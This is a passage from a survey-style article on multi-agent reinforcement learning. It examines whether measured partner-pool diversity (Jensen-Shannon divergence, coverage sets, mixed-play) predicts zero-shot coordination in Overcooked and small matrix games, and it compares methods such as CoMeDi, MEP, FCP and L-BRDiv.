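Only Yu and colleagues' trial gave people a choice of recipes, and it had 12 players in each tomato kitchen. Wang and colleagues ran their trial on two onion layouts, not in the multi-recipe kitchens where their methods had differed more. The simulated results from the harder kitchens still need checking with people.

Such a trial would have to give people a reason to use the extra recipes. On Distant Tomato, making onion soup earned the most points, so a player who wanted a high score didn't need a partner who understood tomatoes. Orders that change during the game, or a private bonus for one recipe, would make people's plans differ the way the simulated partners' plans do.

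## Whether measured pool diversity predicts results

Measuring the diversity of partner pools tests the diversity claim more directly than comparing complete training methods. If the claim is right, a diversity objective should increase a pool's measured diversity, and agents trained with more diverse pools should do better with partners they haven't trained with.

### Measuring the differences within a pool

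Zhang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares what the members of a pool would do in the same state. For $n$ agents it is the part of population entropy that comes from differences between the members, averaged over game states $s$:

$$\text{JSD} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(s) \,\|\, \bar\pi(s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\bar\pi(s)$ is the pool's average policy in state $s$. The score equals the entropy of the average policy minus the members' average entropy, so eight cooks who all move at random score 0.

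Suppose that in some state four of eight agents always go up and the other four always go right. The average policy is an even split, with an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Each agent's own choice is certain, with an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 0.69, even though the pool contains only two kinds of agent. If seven agents went up and only one went right, the divergence would still be 0.38. Because a pool can be varied overall and still contain duplicates, Zhang and colleagues also report the divergence of the least different pair, which is 0 in both cases.

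The researchers recorded games that each agent played with itself, then compared all eight agents' choices in the states that came up. The table shows the pool's divergence, with the divergence of the most similar pair in brackets.

| Layout | CoMeDi | MEP | FCP | CECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.467 (0.155) | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.222 (0.093) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.389 (0.079) | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.387 (0.151) |
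| Coordination Ring | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.245 (0.089) |
| Forced Coordination | 0.342 (0.088) | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.308 (0.127) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.334 (0.131) |
| Average (lowest pair) | 0.429 (0.079) | 0.336 (0.005) | 0.309 (0.067) | 0.299 (0.089) |

CoMeDi's diversity objective seems to work, since in all five kitchens its pool was more varied than that of FCP, which has no such objective. MEP's pool was more varied than FCP's in only three kitchens, and in Forced Coordination it had the lowest divergence of all and two almost identical members. Zhang and colleagues take the low pair scores as a sign that the diversity methods settled on a few conventions, but the bracketed figure describes only one of the 28 pairs in a pool of eight agents.

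The measurement also counts choices that may be arbitrary. A cook who always circles clockwise never reaches some of the states that come up in an anticlockwise cook's games, but its choices in those states still count towards the pool's diversity.

### The most varied pool and the best teammate

CECP had the least varied pool on average, yet it did best with people. The methods differed in more than their pools, which weakens this result as evidence against the diversity claim. CECP's partners and final agent trained in a vast number of generated kitchens, while FCP, MEP and CoMeDi trained in one kitchen at a time.

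Training in many kitchens can improve teamwork by itself. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained self-play agents on between one and 10,000 generated levels of four games, including a version of Overcooked. In all four, agents that had trained on more levels did better on 100 new ones. In Overcooked, training on more levels also helped on a level that every agent had trained on. Pairs generally scored lower there if one partner had trained only on that level, although two such agents worked together fairly well. CECP could therefore have succeeded because of its kitchens or its prediction task, even though its pool was unremarkable.

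A fairer comparison would leave out CECP and test whether CoMeDi, MEP and FCP finished in that order with people, as they did on average diversity. Zhang and colleagues plot these methods' scores without giving exact values, and the only ranking they report is CECP's lead over the rest. Their trial therefore doesn't show whether the more varied pools produced better teammates.

Other trials allow a rough comparison of MEP and FCP. In the trial that Wang and colleagues ran to check ZSC-Eval, MEP ranked above FCP on Coordination Ring and below it on Counter Circuit. Both rankings match the order of the two methods' pools in Zhang and colleagues' diversity scores. In the smaller trial by Biswas and colleagues, however, MEP outscored FCP on Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, the two layouts where FCP's pool had been more varied. The diversity scores therefore matched the results in two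 of the four comparisons, but the pools were measured in one laboratory and the agents were trained in others. The two pools' diversity scores on Counter Circuit differed by only 0.011, which could easily be noise.

More direct evidence comes from *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, a workshop paper by Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Hedayatian and colleagues found that the most behaviourally diverse Overcooked pool led to worse coordination with new partners, and that several measures of diversity predicted performance poorly.

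### Larger pools

The simplest way to make a pool more varied is to add members. McKee and colleagues tested this with a measure they call expected action variation, which is roughly the probability that two randomly chosen members act differently in the same state. It ranges from 0, where all members act the same, to 1. For example, if eight agents split evenly between two actions, 16 of the 28 pairs differ, which gives 0.57.

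Researchers trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. The agents in each population learned by playing with each other, so a population of one was ordinary self-play. Larger populations were more varied in every game, even though training had no diversity objective. The agents then played with members of other populations. Agents from larger populations did better in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, a contest between two teams of two. They did no better in HarvestPatch, where six players share apples that stop regrowing if the group picks too many, or in Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding.

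Even where larger populations helped, most of the benefit came from the first few agents added. In Capture the Flag, the researchers also trained a population of 16 and rated every population on the Elo scale used in chess. The rating rose from 751 for one agent to 936 for two, 1,042 for four, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for 16. The first doubling added 185 points and the last added 22. Overcooked showed the same pattern, so going from no variety to some evidently mattered more than adding further variety.

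Adding partners to a pool also helps less if they resemble the ones already in it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, separately trained MEP pools behaved much alike. FCP and COLE, which have no explicit mechanism for making added partners different, did no better with the largest pools than with the middle-sized ones.

The agent that learns from the pool may be another bottleneck. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, varied the pool on Counter Circuit from five partners to 75 and compared two ways of using it. One was the usual method of training a single best response to the whole pool. The other has three steps:

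1. Pair up the training partners and group together those that cooperate well.
2. Train a separate best response for each group.
3. During a game, infer the partner's intentions, estimate which group it belongs to and use the matching response.

With 25 new partners, both approaches improved as the pool grew, but the grouped responses improved more. Ni and colleagues think that a single agent tends to learn a general policy that works tolerably with every partner but doesn't adapt to any of them. If so, a test that trains one best response per pool will understate the benefit of a more varied pool.

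Ni and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily conflict with FCP's lack of improvement. They gave each training partner a randomly drawn reward, as HSP does, so a new partner was more likely to add a new habit than one that differed only in its random seed. The 25 test partners also had randomly drawn rewards, which probably made the larger pools look more useful than they would be with people.

### Differences that call for no new response

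A diversity score can be high because the partners differ in ways that don't matter to a teammate. Sarkar and colleagues showed this with a small game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's and can reach two good outcomes, S and G. Many conventions lead to S, and they all work together, but only one leads to G, and it is incompatible with the rest.

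Methods that reward different actions usually fill the pool with S conventions, because there are so many of them. Such a pool can have high divergence, but an agent trained with it never practices with a partner who aims for G. CoMeDi gives a new convention no credit for points it could also score when playing with an existing one. Once the pool contains one S convention, another S convention gets no credit, so the second convention CoMeDi finds is reliably G.

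McKee and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has the same weakness, because different actions can have identical outcomes. Wang and colleagues choose test partners using best-response diversity, which partly avoids this problem by comparing the best responses to each partner.

### Partners that refuse to cooperate

Rewarding incompatibility also invites sabotage. CoMeDi's defence, called mixed-play, is to reward ordinary cooperation from positions reached partly with a stranger.

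Sarkar and colleagues measured the effect of mixed-play in the game Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they earn a high reward for landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. A perfect game scores 2. The researchers trained one convention by self-play, then trained a second that was meant to be incompatible with it, repeating the second step with different weights on mixed-play.

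| Weight on mixed-play | Score with itself | Score with the first convention | Games in which a player stepped off | Score with a new hand-written partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The "stepped off" column covers games with the first convention, which, unlike the hand-written partner, doesn't tend to move left. Without mixed-play, the second convention had its lowest score with the first, partly because it jumped off the beam. That low score made it look the most different, but it was also the worst match for the hand-written partner. With too much mixed-play, the two conventions were no longer very different. At a weight of 1, they played a perfect game together 24% of the time.

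The kind of diversity an objective rewards also seems to matter a lot when agents play with people. Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play Coordination Ring with four agents. The agent trained with CoMeDi's conventions scored 3.68 on average, while one trained with conventions found without mixed-play scored 2.48. An agent from ADAP, a method that rewards different actions, scored 2.24, barely more than the self-play agent's 2.08. This is some of the best evidence that a diversity objective can help agents play with people.

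Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that CoMeDi doesn't fully solve the problem. They propose that every training partner should be a best response to at least one possible teammate. In their example, the agent chooses A or B, and a partner that always plays E loses a point whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn nothing from it. The rule excludes E because it is never the partner's best move. The rule still allows D, which is the partner's best move if the agent plays B and therefore teaches the agent to play B more often.

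Taken literally, the rule allows sabotage in longer games. A cook that works perfectly with its usual partner is a best response to that partner, even if it ruins the soup with anyone else. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues address this by training each partner to play competently from every state it visits in training, including those it reaches with the agent being trained.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, disagree with excluding saboteurs, since a real teammate might behave like one. But they accept that saboteurs are hard to learn from, because the agent succeeds only if it happens to copy the moves of a saboteur's usual partner.

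### What a pool needs to cover

Rahman and colleagues also offer a theory of which partners a training pool needs. They define a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In their theory, a good training pool needs one partner for each policy in the minimum set, and any further variety is redundant.

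They illustrate this with a game in which two players each walk to a corner of a grid. The reward depends on which corners they choose:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner who always goes to one corner is to go there too, so the minimum coverage set has four policies. A pool of four should contain one partner for each corner. However, an objective that rewards incompatibility can prefer a worse pool. Suppose it adds up the partners' scores with their own kind and subtracts $\alpha$ times the total score of all the mixed pairings within the pool:

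- One partner for each corner gives $36 - 24\alpha$.
- Two partners for A and two for B give $40 - 20\alpha$.

The pool with duplicates scores higher for every positive $\alpha$, so tuning $\alpha$ can't fix the objective. An agent trained with that pool may never learn to go to C or D, and would then earn 6 instead of 8 with partners who do. If we treat the choice of corner as a single action, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would correctly rank the complete pool higher, at 1.39 compared with 0.69 for the pool with duplicates. A measure based on actions can therefore succeed where one based on incompatibility fails, although the reverse happened in Blind Bandits.

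Rahman and colleagues' own method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed penalty with a constraint. Each partner must score higher with its designated response than with any other partner's response, by at least a small margin. Duplicates break this constraint because their responses are interchangeable. The complete pool satisfies it, since even a partner at C earns 8 with its own response and at most 6 with the others.

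L-BRDiv found all four corners, while two methods with fixed penalties did not. Its agents also did clearly better with hand-written partners in this game and two others. In a simpler version of the corner game, where players who choose different corners always earn nothing, the older methods also found all four corners and L-BRDiv had no advantage. These results support a narrower form of the diversity claim, that a more varied pool helps if it adds partners that need a new response. The results come from four small games and four training runs per method, with no human players.

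An agent may also not need to cover every possible partner to work well with people. Sarkar and colleagues compared how their players behaved on Coordination Ring with CoMeDi's eight conventions. Twenty of the 25 players mostly followed the first convention, which came from plain self-play, and three of the eight matched almost none of the play. But no player kept to one convention throughout, so an agent that knew only the most popular one would still have faced unfamiliar behavior.
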